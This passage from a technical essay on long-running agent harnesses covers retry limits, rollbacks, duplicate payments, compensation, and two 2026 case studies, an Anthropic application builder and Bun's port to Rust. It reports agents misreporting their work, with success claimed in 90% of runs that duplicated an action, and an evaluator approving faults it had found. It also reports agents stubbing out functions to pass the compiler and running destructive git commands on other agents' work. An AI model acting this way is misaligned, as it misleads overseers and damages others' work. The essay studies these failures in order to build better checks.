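As N grows, the second factor approaches 1, so the chance of success can't rise above 1 − q. For a hard step that the worker gets wrong 90% of the time, with the same gate as before, s is 0.27 and q is two thirds. One attempt gives a correct accepted result 9% of the time, five attempts 26%, and unlimited attempts 33%. Over the same attempts, the chance of a wrong accepted result rises from 18% to 53% and then to 67%.

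The formula applies to one step at a time, and averaging over steps of different difficulty before using it gives results that are too optimistic. In Iyengar's data, the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved a mathematics problem 27% of the time on average. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten attempts would have produced at least one correct answer for 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Giving some of the attempts to a second model, Gemma-7B, would have added 5 percentage points if the models' failures had been independent, but it added only 1.6 because both models failed on many of the same problems.

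A builder who changes the worker should also review the cap. On one set of programming tests, the share of wrong solutions that passed ranged from 1.5% for the weak model Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them are the kind the tests miss.

Allowing no retries can also reduce the number of problems solved. When each agent had a single attempt at a set of software repairs, adding a model as a gate lowered the share of problems solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the model rejected correct repairs and the agents couldn't try again.

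Without measurements, two or three attempts per step is a reasonable starting point. The harness should record the attempt number of every accepted piece, so that inspectors can see when further attempts start to do more harm than good. It must also keep the attempt count outside the checkpoint, or each rollback will reset it. Nested gates also need a limit on total attempts. If a step allows three attempts and the stage around it can also run three times, the worker gets nine attempts, and an impossible step then gets through 87% of the time.

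When the attempts run out, the harness should mark the work as unfinished and stop. The person who takes over needs the original request, the last accepted checkpoint, the reason for each rejection and a list of external effects. They also need a specific question, such as "Can the report leave out the city that has no 2025 accounts?", which is much easier to answer than a notice that the research stage failed.

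### Finding the first error

Going back helps only if the checkpoint was saved before the error, and the defect the evaluator noticed may be a late consequence of an earlier error. Rahman and colleagues had people look for the first mistake in each run. They counted a step as a mistake if it committed the agent to something, was wrong given what the agent knew at the time, and led away from any path that could still solve the task. The second condition excludes reasonable decisions that turned out badly. Two people marked each run independently, and a third settled disagreements.

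Two language models then classified each marked mistake as a new fault or a consequence of an earlier one. Faulty actions, such as invalid commands and repeated steps, made up 45% of all mistakes, but only about a third of these were new faults, compared with 69% of reasoning mistakes and 74% of memory mistakes. When a command is invalid, an evaluator should therefore look for an earlier false assumption, such as that a program was installed. The last step of a run is little help in finding the fault, because it was correct in itself in 84% of failed software and computer-use runs.

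Language models are poor at finding the first mistake in a failed run. In a test of six models, the best identified the exact step in 26.8% of failed software runs and 32.3% of failed computer-use runs. Counting answers within three steps as correct raised the best results to 49% and 54%. None of the six is among the strongest models of late 2026, so newer ones may do better. Recognizing that a run had failed was easier, but the models were biased. On software runs, GPT-5.5 caught 82% of failures, but about two in five of its alarms were false, while Claude Opus 4.6 caught only 32% of failures.

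A smaller model can learn the task. The researchers trained Scout, a model with four billion parameters, on 1,904 runs in which every step had a label. It learned first from written explanations of the correct labels, then from rewards for its own judgments. On failed runs, the researchers multiplied its accuracy on correct steps by its accuracy on wrong steps, so a model that called every step correct would score zero for its step labels. Averaging the two accuracies would have given that model 50%. Scout located first mistakes better than the much larger models, including in scientific data analysis, which wasn't part of its training.

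Using Scout to choose the best of several finished attempts raised success from 81.8% to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench and from 75.6% to 78.0% on the software problems of SWE-bench Verified. These gains show that Scout's judgments are useful, but they don't show how well it would choose a checkpoint.

To locate a mistake, a harness should start with evidence that doesn't depend on a model's judgment. It can trace a wrong number back through the saved sources or run the failed criterion on older checkpoints. If it has to rely on a model, it should restore a checkpoint from several steps before the suspected mistake. Going back slightly too far repeats some correct steps, but that is better than leaving the error in place and wasting the attempt.

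*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* describes a way to search for a checkpoint without knowing the exact step that caused the failure. A model diagnoses the failure and picks the part of the run that probably caused it. It then reads a short summary of each checkpoint in that part and chooses the latest one in which the cause is absent. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, this search led to more successes than restarting or choosing a checkpoint in one pass.

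In about 43% of the failed runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, the failure built up gradually without a single decisive mistake. For such runs, returning to the accepted plan is probably better than searching for one bad step.

### What the worker should remember

After a rollback, the harness has to determine how much information about the failed attempt to give the worker. Models make more mistakes when their context contains earlier ones, which is a reason to remove the failed attempt completely. But a worker with no record of it may make the same choice again.

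Zhuang and colleagues measured both effects by removing one part of their method at a time. The lesson in the table is a note the agent writes before going back, about what it tried and learned.

| What happens when the agent goes back | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Files and context return to the checkpoint, and the lesson stays | 87.8% |
| Only the files return, and the lesson stays | 65.9% |
| The agent can't go back and repairs the current state | 62.2% |
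| Files and context return, without a lesson | 51.2% |
| Only the context returns, and the lesson stays | 43.9% |

Two of the partial versions did worse than no rollback. One restored only the agent's context, leaving it with files that didn't match its memory. The other kept no lesson from the failed attempt, so the agent risked repeating the decisions that had failed.

The lesson can mislead the agent if it describes things that the rollback has undone. Suppose the library agent notes that "the figures for cities one to six are in the spreadsheet", and the harness then restores an empty spreadsheet. If the agent trusts the note, it will start with city seven. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* avoids this with a four-part memory: the objective of the task, facts about the environment, what earlier attempts achieved, and why the latest one failed. The memory never describes the current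 state, which the agent has to read from the restored checkpoint. It can therefore include the fact that the audited accounts are on the finance department's page, but not a note that row six is complete.

The explanation of a failure must also include the conditions in which it occurred. If a city's website was down for an hour and the agent noted that the city publishes no accounts, it would not look for them on the next attempt. In this method, the explanation is kept only until the next failure, and it becomes a permanent fact about the environment only if several attempts support it.

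With DeepSeek-V3, the full method succeeded on 76.8% of the ScienceWorld tasks. Keeping the lessons without restoring the state gave 70.5%, restoring the state without keeping the lessons gave 69.4%, and an agent with no recovery method reached 67.9%. Averaged over three benchmarks, the method beat the best alternative by 3.0 to 6.6 percentage points, depending on the model. It came second in one of the nine comparisons, on general research questions with a limit of 24 steps. That limit may have left too few steps for new attempts after a rollback.

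Going back more often didn't help. The full method adapted its review schedule to how the run was going and averaged 0.92 rollbacks per task. With a fixed schedule, rollbacks rose to 1.17 per task and success fell to 69.0%. GA-Rollback, an earlier method, went back about three times per task and succeeded on only 53.5% of tasks, less than the agent with no recovery method. In the full method, a request from the agent to go back only starts a review, and the reviewer can tell the agent to continue.

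*Travel Back To Move Forward* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train the worker itself to abandon an unproductive attempt before the task has failed. The harness would still have to enforce the cap, because an agent that decides when to go back could do so indefinitely.

### Effects that a rollback can't undo

Restoring an agent's files doesn't reverse a payment it has already made. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a restored agent can pay the same person twice. A user asks an agent to send Bob $500. The bank recognizes repeated requests by their reference number, but the agent makes up that number itself, so after a restore it can send the same request with a new number and the bank will treat it as a new payment.

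| Event | What the agent's record shows | What the bank has paid |
|---|---|---|
| The harness saves a checkpoint | No payment | $0 |
| The agent sends $500 with reference A | One payment | $500 |
| A receipt service returns a malformed reply, and the agent crashes | One payment | $500 |
| The harness restores the checkpoint | No payment | $500 |
| The agent sends $500 with reference B | One payment | $1,000 |

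An ordinary program could have saved its reference number and sent an identical request, but the agent writes its request again, and the new wording or number can make it look like a different payment. Setting the model to always choose its most likely output doesn't reliably prevent this, because small rounding differences in the hardware can still change the text. The same thing can happen without a crash if a gate rejects some work and the harness goes back to a point before a payment.

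Zheng and colleagues tested an agent using the model Qwen3-32B in a simulated bank. The agent paid twice in all ten trials in which the harness restored a checkpoint, and in none of the ten trials without a checkpoint. They also found reports of related problems in 12 agent frameworks, including emails sent twice and cards charged twice. None of the 12 guaranteed that an action would take effect exactly once.

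### Preventing the second payment

The safest remedy is to hold the action back until the gate accepts the work. For a payment, the agent writes the recipient, amount and purpose into a request, and the harness sends it only after acceptance. If the gate rejects the work, the harness deletes the unsent request with the rest of the rejected work. This doesn't work when a later step needs the action's result, such as a booking number. In that case, the action needs its own gate immediately before it.

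The harness should also record every external action in a log that a rollback doesn't change. It has to write the entry before sending the request, because otherwise a crash between sending and logging would leave no record of the request. When the reply arrives, the harness adds it to the entry.

ACRFence, a defence proposed by Zheng and colleagues, uses such a log after a rollback. A small language model compares each new request with the recorded ones, ignoring details such as reference numbers and times. If the purpose is the same, the agent receives the recorded reply and the request isn't sent again. If the recipient or another important detail differs, the system blocks the request, shows the earlier entry and requires an explicit decision to start a new branch of the work. The researchers haven't built or tested this defence, and the model could misjudge a request. Where the important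 fields are known in advance, ordinary code can compare them more reliably.

A fixed request identifier makes the comparison unnecessary if the receiving service supports it. The harness creates one identifier for each intended action, for example from the run and step numbers, and sends it with every attempt. A service that has already carried out a request with that identifier returns the original result. The model must not generate the identifier, because it may generate a new one after a rollback.

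In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested how much these identifiers help. Across 25,930 runs, nine models used simulated services for payments, email, social media and other tasks. Some of the services' replies never arrived, so the agent couldn't tell whether its request had failed, succeeded or was still on its way.

When a reply was lost, the six strongest models usually checked what had happened before trying again, and duplicated the action in only 0.5% of cases. When the original request was still on its way, they found no record of it when they checked, and duplicated the action in 56% of cases. When the network delivered one request twice, the duplication rate was 74%, because the agent saw no error and had no reason to check.

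In four of the models, offering an identifier for every action lowered the overall rate of duplicates from 28% to 4%. In tests with delayed requests, none of the 432 repeats that reused the original identifier caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the identifier out of the first request or changed it for the second.

Many services don't accept identifiers, so the harness has to check the state of external systems again when a run resumes. For the payment to Bob, it would ask the bank for recent transfers before letting the agent continue. This works well only if the bank's list is up to date. After a lost reply, agents that checked before repeating a request caused duplicates in 0.8% of cases when the service showed changes immediately, and in 13.4% when its records lagged.

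Waiting before the check helps if the longest possible delay is short and known. A two-minute wait led to the right result in 99% of runs when every delayed request took 90 seconds, but a one-hour wait did so in only 84% of runs when delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours. No fixed wait is completely safe unless the service guarantees a maximum delay, because an empty record looks the same whether a request has failed or is about to arrive.

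If the harness can't find out what happened, it should ask a person who can. Li's agents duplicated actions less often with a service that had no way to look up past actions (13%) than with services that did (about 30%). When they couldn't check, they usually asked a human operator, who could see the true state. An evaluator shouldn't rely on the agent's final report, because agents reported completing the task in 90% of the runs where they had duplicated an action.

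A restored checkpoint may contain a manager's approval that the agent has already used, with no record of its use. Zheng and colleagues cite a fault report about Vault, a program that stores passwords and access keys, in which single-use access codes reappeared after someone restored an old copy. The service that accepts approvals should keep its own list of used ones, outside any checkpoint. Each approval should also name the exact action, so that the harness must request a new approval if the recipient or amount changes after a rollback.

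### Compensating for what has already happened

When an external effect is wrong, the remaining option is compensation, a new action that offsets it. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described a systematic way to do this for databases, called a saga. A saga divides a long job into steps T₁ to Tₙ and gives each step a compensating action, C₁ to Cₙ. If the job fails after step j, the system runs the compensating actions in reverse order, from Cⱼ to C₁.

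If an agent books a train, reserves a hotel and then finds that the conference is full, the harness cancels the hotel first and then the train. This order matters when a later step depends on an earlier one, for instance when a hotel discount requires a valid train booking.

Compensation doesn't restore the original situation. The railway may keep a fee, and Bob may already have spent the extra $500. Li counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent refunds it, because the customer was charged twice. Some actions can't be offset at all. If the library agent emails a wrong ranking to ten cities, a second email can correct the ranking, but the recipients will still have read the first. A plan should therefore put the actions hardest to reverse as late as possible, after the gates most likely to reject the work.

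A refund or cancellation is itself an external effect, so it needs a log entry and a fixed identifier. Without them, a crash could lead to two refunds. It can also fail, for example because a hotel's cancellation deadline has passed. The harness can retry it with the same identifier up to a limit. If every attempt fails, the harness has to pass the case to a person, with a list of what it has and hasn't reversed.

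## Two software projects built with checkpoints and gates

Two projects from 2026 show how these parts work together over hours or days. In one, an engineer at Anthropic built a harness that turns a short request into a working application. In the other, the creator of Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, had agents translate its source code into another programming language. Neither project measured the error rates of its gates, but both accounts describe faults that the checks caught and others that they missed.

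### Anthropic's application builder

Prithvi Rajasekaran described the harness in a March 2026 post for Anthropic. InfoQ's *Anthropic Designs Three-Agent Harness Supports Long-Running Full-Stack AI Development* identifies him as an engineering lead at Anthropic Labs. He had noticed that agents confidently praised their own work even when it was plainly mediocre, especially in design, where no test can determine whether the work is good.

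He therefore began with web pages. A model can't consistently judge whether a page is beautiful, so he wrote four narrower criteria: design quality (whether colours, type and layout form a whole), originality, craft (basics such as spacing and contrast) and functionality. He gave the evaluator scored examples to bring its judgments closer to his own. The evaluator opened each page in a browser, used it and wrote a critique, and the generator revised the page 5 to 15 times.

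Pages improved as soon as the generator's prompt included the criteria, before the generator had received any critique, so part of the benefit came from the criteria alone. The phrase "museum quality" in the criteria had the side effect of making the designs look more alike. Rajasekaran regularly preferred a middle version to the last one, which is a reason to keep every version the evaluator has judged.

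One of the application builder's three roles is a planner, which expands a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. Rajasekaran told the planner to leave out detailed technical decisions, because a wrong one would spread into everything built on it. The post mentions no evaluator for the specification, so if the planner misread the request, the mistake could have reached every later stage.

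The generator then built one feature at a time, in stages called sprints. Before each sprint, it proposed in a file what it would build and how to verify the result, and the evaluator reviewed the proposal, also through files, until the two agreed. The agreement for the third sprint, which covered a level editor for video games, contained 27 criteria. The generator also had git, which stores successive versions of the code.

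After each sprint, the evaluator used the running application through a browser as a user would, and tested its API and database. It graded product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any grade fell below its threshold, the sprint failed and the generator received a detailed list of defects to fix. The post describes no rollback after a failed sprint.

For the first test, Rajasekaran gave Claude Opus 4.5 the same request twice, once as a single agent and once in the harness. He asked for a program for making simple video games, with a mode for playing them. The single agent's program looked right, but the characters didn't respond to the controls. The code connecting the characters to the running game was broken, and nothing on the screen showed this.

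In the harness, the planner turned the request into 16 features spread over ten sprints, and the finished program's game worked. The run cost more than 20 times as much as the single agent's, and some faults remained. A character that jumped onto a platform overlapped it, and one level had a wall too high to jump over. Neither version made clear that users had to create characters before filling a level. The agreed criteria presumably didn't cover these points.

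### An evaluator that excused what it found

The evaluator needed several rounds of tuning. In early runs, it found real faults, then judged them not serious and approved the work. Its tests were also superficial and missed less obvious faults. Rajasekaran read its logs, looked for verdicts he disagreed with, and changed its prompt accordingly. Even after this, it missed small layout problems and faults in deeply nested features that it had not tested thoroughly.

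Hard thresholds can't prevent this kind of false acceptance, because the evaluator that excuses a fault also assigns the grade. One remedy is to let ordinary code compute the verdict from the recorded findings, as in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, so that a later argument can't cancel a failure. But a mistaken finding then also blocks the work until someone corrects it.

The tuning made Rajasekaran's own judgment the standard. That is reasonable for matters of taste, but the post doesn't report how the tuned evaluator performed on a separate set of known faults. A builder who repeats this procedure should keep some examples out of the tuning and measure both error rates on them.

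### Dropping the gate after each stage

The harness was slow and expensive, so Rajasekaran tried to simplify it. He first removed many parts at once, but performance fell and he couldn't tell which parts had mattered. He then removed one part at a time.

Meanwhile, Anthropic released Opus 4.6, which could work coherently for longer. Rajasekaran removed the sprints and had the evaluator judge the application only after the generator had finished. He kept the planner, because without it the generator built applications with fewer features.

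With this version, he requested a browser-based music production program. The run took about four hours and cost $124, and the generator worked for more than two of those hours without sprints. The evaluator then found that several central features were displayed but didn't work. For example, users couldn't move clips along the timeline, and the instruments had no controls. In its second report, the evaluator found that the record button turned on but recorded no sound, and that users couldn't split clips or resize them by dragging.

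The finished program had a working arrangement view, mixer and playback controls. But the evaluator was of limited use for judging the music, because Claude can't hear.

Rajasekaran concluded that an evaluator is worth using when a task is beyond what the current model does reliably alone. With Opus 4.5, the applications were close to that limit, and the evaluator caught significant faults throughout the build. With Opus 4.6, many of the same tasks were within the model's abilities, so checking them added unnecessary overhead, but the evaluator still helped with the parts that remained difficult.

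### When a gate stops being worth its cost

A gate after each stage saves money if catching faults early saves more than the gate costs. Suppose a check costs $5, catches 80% of faulty stages and rejects 10% of sound ones. Each needless rejection wastes $10, and a fault found at the end costs $60 more to fix than one found immediately. If e is the share of stages with a fault, the gate saves an average of 0.8 × 60 × e, or 48e, dollars per stage and costs an average of 5 + 0.1 × 10 × (1 − e) dollars.

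| Share of stages with a fault | Saving per stage | Cost per stage |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | $14.40 | $5.70 |
| 12% | $5.76 | $5.88 |
| 5% | $2.40 | $5.95 |

The gate therefore costs more than it saves once the share of faulty stages falls below about 12%. A final check can still be worthwhile at much lower fault rates. If each of ten stages has an independent 5% chance of a fault, there is a 40% chance that at least one is faulty. A final check that costs $20 and has the same error rates as the gate then pays for itself if a faulty delivery would do at least about $65 of harm.

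The amount of work a late repair takes matters as much as the error rate. If checking after every sprint had been the best schedule, the square-root rule would justify a single check after ten sprints only if the error rate had fallen about a hundredfold. But the rule assumes that the agent repeats all the work since the last check, whereas Rajasekaran's generator repaired the finished application. This works well when a feature is missing, but it can require extensive rework when much of what was built later depends on a faulty foundation, such as a badly designed database.

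A builder can use the gate's log to decide. In the example, the gate breaks even when it catches a real fault in about one stage in ten. If it catches none in 30 consecutive stages, the true rate is probably lower than one in ten. Before deciding, the builder should plant a few faults to confirm that the gate still catches them.

The builder has to repeat the calculation whenever the worker changes. People tend to give better models harder tasks, on which the error rate may be as high as before. The calculation doesn't apply to a gate before an irreversible action.

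### The plan and trial run for Bun

Bun had more than 22 million downloads a month and 535,496 lines of code in the language Zig, not counting comments. In Zig, programmers have to release memory explicitly, and Bun's bug lists contained many cases of memory released too early, twice or never. The compiler for Rust, another language, rejects most such errors outside sections marked "unsafe", where it checks less.

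In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes porting Bun to Rust in 11 days in May 2026. He created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. For much of the work, he used a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, running up to 64 instances at once. The table shows what the process saved at each stage and what decided whether the work was good enough.

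| Stage | Saved | Judge | Criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Two guide files | Model reviewers, then Sumner | Sound rules for translation, with no conflicts between the guides |
| Trial run | Three translated files | Two model reviewers per file | Same behaviour as the Zig file, guides followed |
| Translation | Commits of individual files | Two model reviewers | No faults found |
| Compilation | List of errors, then fixes | Compiler and two model reviewers | Code compiles, without dubious workarounds |
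| First commands | Error records, then fixes | The running program and two model reviewers | Commands run without crashing |
| Testing | Failing tests, then fixes | Existing test suite and two model reviewers | All tests pass on six platforms |
| Merge | Bun's main branch | Sumner | All tests passed and had really run |

Sumner spent three hours discussing with Claude how to express patterns from the Zig code in Rust, and Claude wrote the result into a guide. A second guide recorded how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. Before any translation depended on the guides, two reviewers checked each proposed entry in the second one, and other reviewers looked for conflicts between the two. Sumner also read both.

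He then tried the process on 3 of the 1,448 files. The trial didn't show what would happen when many agents shared one copy of the repository. About two minutes into the full run, one agent used a git command that temporarily sets aside uncommitted changes. Another restored changes that had been set aside, and a third used a command that discards uncommitted changes. Each command was harmless for an agent working alone but could remove or alter other agents' work in a shared copy.

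Sumner had the instructions changed to let agents use git only to commit specific files, and later divided the work among four copies of the repository. Having the harness block the dangerous commands would have been more reliable. He later added enforced limits when some tests used up the machine's memory and disk space, but the machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

### Review, compiler and tests

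For every change, one instance of Claude wrote the code, two others reviewed it, and another applied their suggestions. The reviewers worked in separate contexts and didn't see the implementer's reasoning. Their instructions were to assume the code was wrong and find out how.

In one case, the code handed an object to a library that would finish closing it slightly later. Rust would have freed the object's memory before then, and the library would have kept using that memory and then freed it again. The code compiled without errors, but a reviewer noticed the fault before the merge.

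This review was closer to advice than to a gate. Sumner doesn't mention a second review after the fixes, or a rule that blocked a commit while a reviewer's objection was open. The compiler and the test suite were stricter, because the port couldn't be finished until it compiled and passed the tests.

Once the agents had translated all the files, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors. The harness saved the errors by file and distributed them among the agents. When a function didn't compile, some agents replaced it with an empty one that compiled but did nothing. Others added long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and within a few hours both habits had stopped.

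The final gate was Bun's own test suite. It was written in TypeScript, which Bun runs, so the same tests worked for the Zig and Rust versions. Willison (2026) calls this crucial to the port, because the suite could show whether the new program behaved like the old one. On one Linux system alone, it contained 60,624 tests with almost 1.4 million checks.

Two days after the first full test run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. By 11 May, every platform had passed the suite at least once, but failures kept returning. Sumner merged the port on 14 May, after all six platforms had passed. He reports that the agents didn't skip or delete any tests, and he confirmed by hand that the tests were actually running. He doesn't say whether the harness prevented agents from editing the tests.

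Sumner supervised the work for most of the 11 days. He read the agents' output, and when he found a recurring fault, he had Claude change the process that produced it instead of correcting the code by hand. At public prices, the model use before the merge would have cost about $165,000. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

### Regressions and criticism after the merge

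By July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, things the port had broken, and his team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. In one case, a function call was inside an assertion, a statement that checks an assumption while the program runs. The Zig version always made the call, but the Rust version used a kind of assertion that the compiler removes from release builds. The call was removed with it, and automatic page updates failed in some projects. A test could have caught this only if it ran that feature in a release build.

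Another regression came from a placeholder. In the table that stores long file names, the agents had set a block size to 64 instead of 2,048, with a comment calling it a stand-in. This reduced the number of names Bun could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects reached the new limit and crashed. The line had passed the reviewers, the compiler and the tests. A search for words such as "stand-in" before the merge could have found it.

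Other problems concerned the safety that Rust was supposed to provide. *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), a summary published two days after the merge, describes a report that a function could leave references to memory that was no longer valid, even in code not marked as unsafe. *Bun’s Rust rewrite hardens runtime, HTTP, and installs* (2026) lists 36 security issues the team fixed in the week of the merge, though some may also have been in the Zig code. Bun's AI-generated *Rust codebase audit* (2026) counted 13,365 uses of unsafe code a week after the merge.

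Liu (2026) objects that no human has fully read the port's 6,755 commits. He expects few problems at first, but warns that an engineer investigating an unusual fault months later will face a system that nobody has ever understood. Sumner replies that the Rust code closely follows the structure of the Zig code, which his team knows. He also read much of the Rust code beside the original and checked whether the reviewers were catching discrepancies. The close resemblance makes the code easier to follow, but it also hid most of the known regressions.

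Some evidence also favours the port. Sumner counts 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the Rust version fixes, and Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code has used the new version since June. Prisma, a software company, tested the new version in a production service and found concrete benefits and code that was easier to contribute to. Prisma also says the unsafe code still needs auditing and the translated code still needs review.

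Sumner and colleagues announced the first stable Rust version in *Bun 1.4* (2026) on 20 August. Two weeks later, *Bun v1.4.1* (2026) listed about 15 fixes for regressions in that version. For example, some network requests had timed out too early, and a function for deleting directories had stopped working in one of its modes. These regressions can't simply be added to the 19, because the stable version also contained many new features and the notes don't give the cause of each regression. Ordinary updates can also break things. Version 1.4.1 broke programs that used a web framework called Elysia, according to Bun's notes for version 1.4.2.

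### A ready-made standard and an invented one

The old program gave Sumner a standard for correct behaviour that the agents hadn't written, and the tests let a machine check much of that behaviour. He could therefore count the remaining failures and keep the agents working until none were left. *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, an issue of the Pragmatic Engineer newsletter, lists an extremely robust test suite among the preconditions for repeating the project, along with a motivated engineer who knows the code and a large budget for model use.

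Rajasekaran had no old program to copy, so his harness had to decide what a game maker should include, turn that into criteria and judge whether the result was pleasant to use. The planner, generator and evaluator all ran on the same model, so they may have made the same mistakes about what the user wanted. A new application can also meet every criterion and still disappoint its user. Bun's tests had gaps too, but when the new version behaved differently from the old one, the team at least had a clear reason to call it a fault.

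The projects may have used different amounts of checking because their stakes differed. Rajasekaran removed the gate that followed each stage when a stronger model became available, while Sumner used a still newer model and had two reviewers examine every change. A fault in Bun can affect many other programs, while one in an experimental music program does little harm. Reviewing small changes also made faults easier to trace than they would have been in a finished port of about a million lines.

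### Limits of the evidence

Both accounts come from Anthropic employees who used the company's models, and each judged a project he had led. The evidence for Bun is easier to check, because its code is public and outside users have reported faults. The main evidence for the application builder is Rajasekaran's own experience using the results.

Neither project included a controlled comparison of its parts. The single agent that built the first game maker had no planner, no evaluator and less than a twentieth of the budget, so we can't credit the better result to the gates alone. The comparison needed a single agent with the same specification and budget. Rajasekaran also changed the model, the harness and the requested application between the two runs he describes in most detail. The post reports no run of Opus 4.6 with sprints on the same request, so his decision to drop the sprints is a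 practical judgment.

Sumner ran the port only once, so nobody knows how many regressions it would have had with one reviewer per change, or with none. The tests might have caught many of the same faults. AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) points out that Bun's team could have restructured the Zig code instead, and that nobody knows which would have cost less.

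Some of this evidence may still be recoverable from Bun's public history, because at least some commits identify the review that prompted them. Someone could undo those fixes one at a time, run the test suite after each, and count how often it still passes. That would show how many of the faults caught in review would have passed the final gate.
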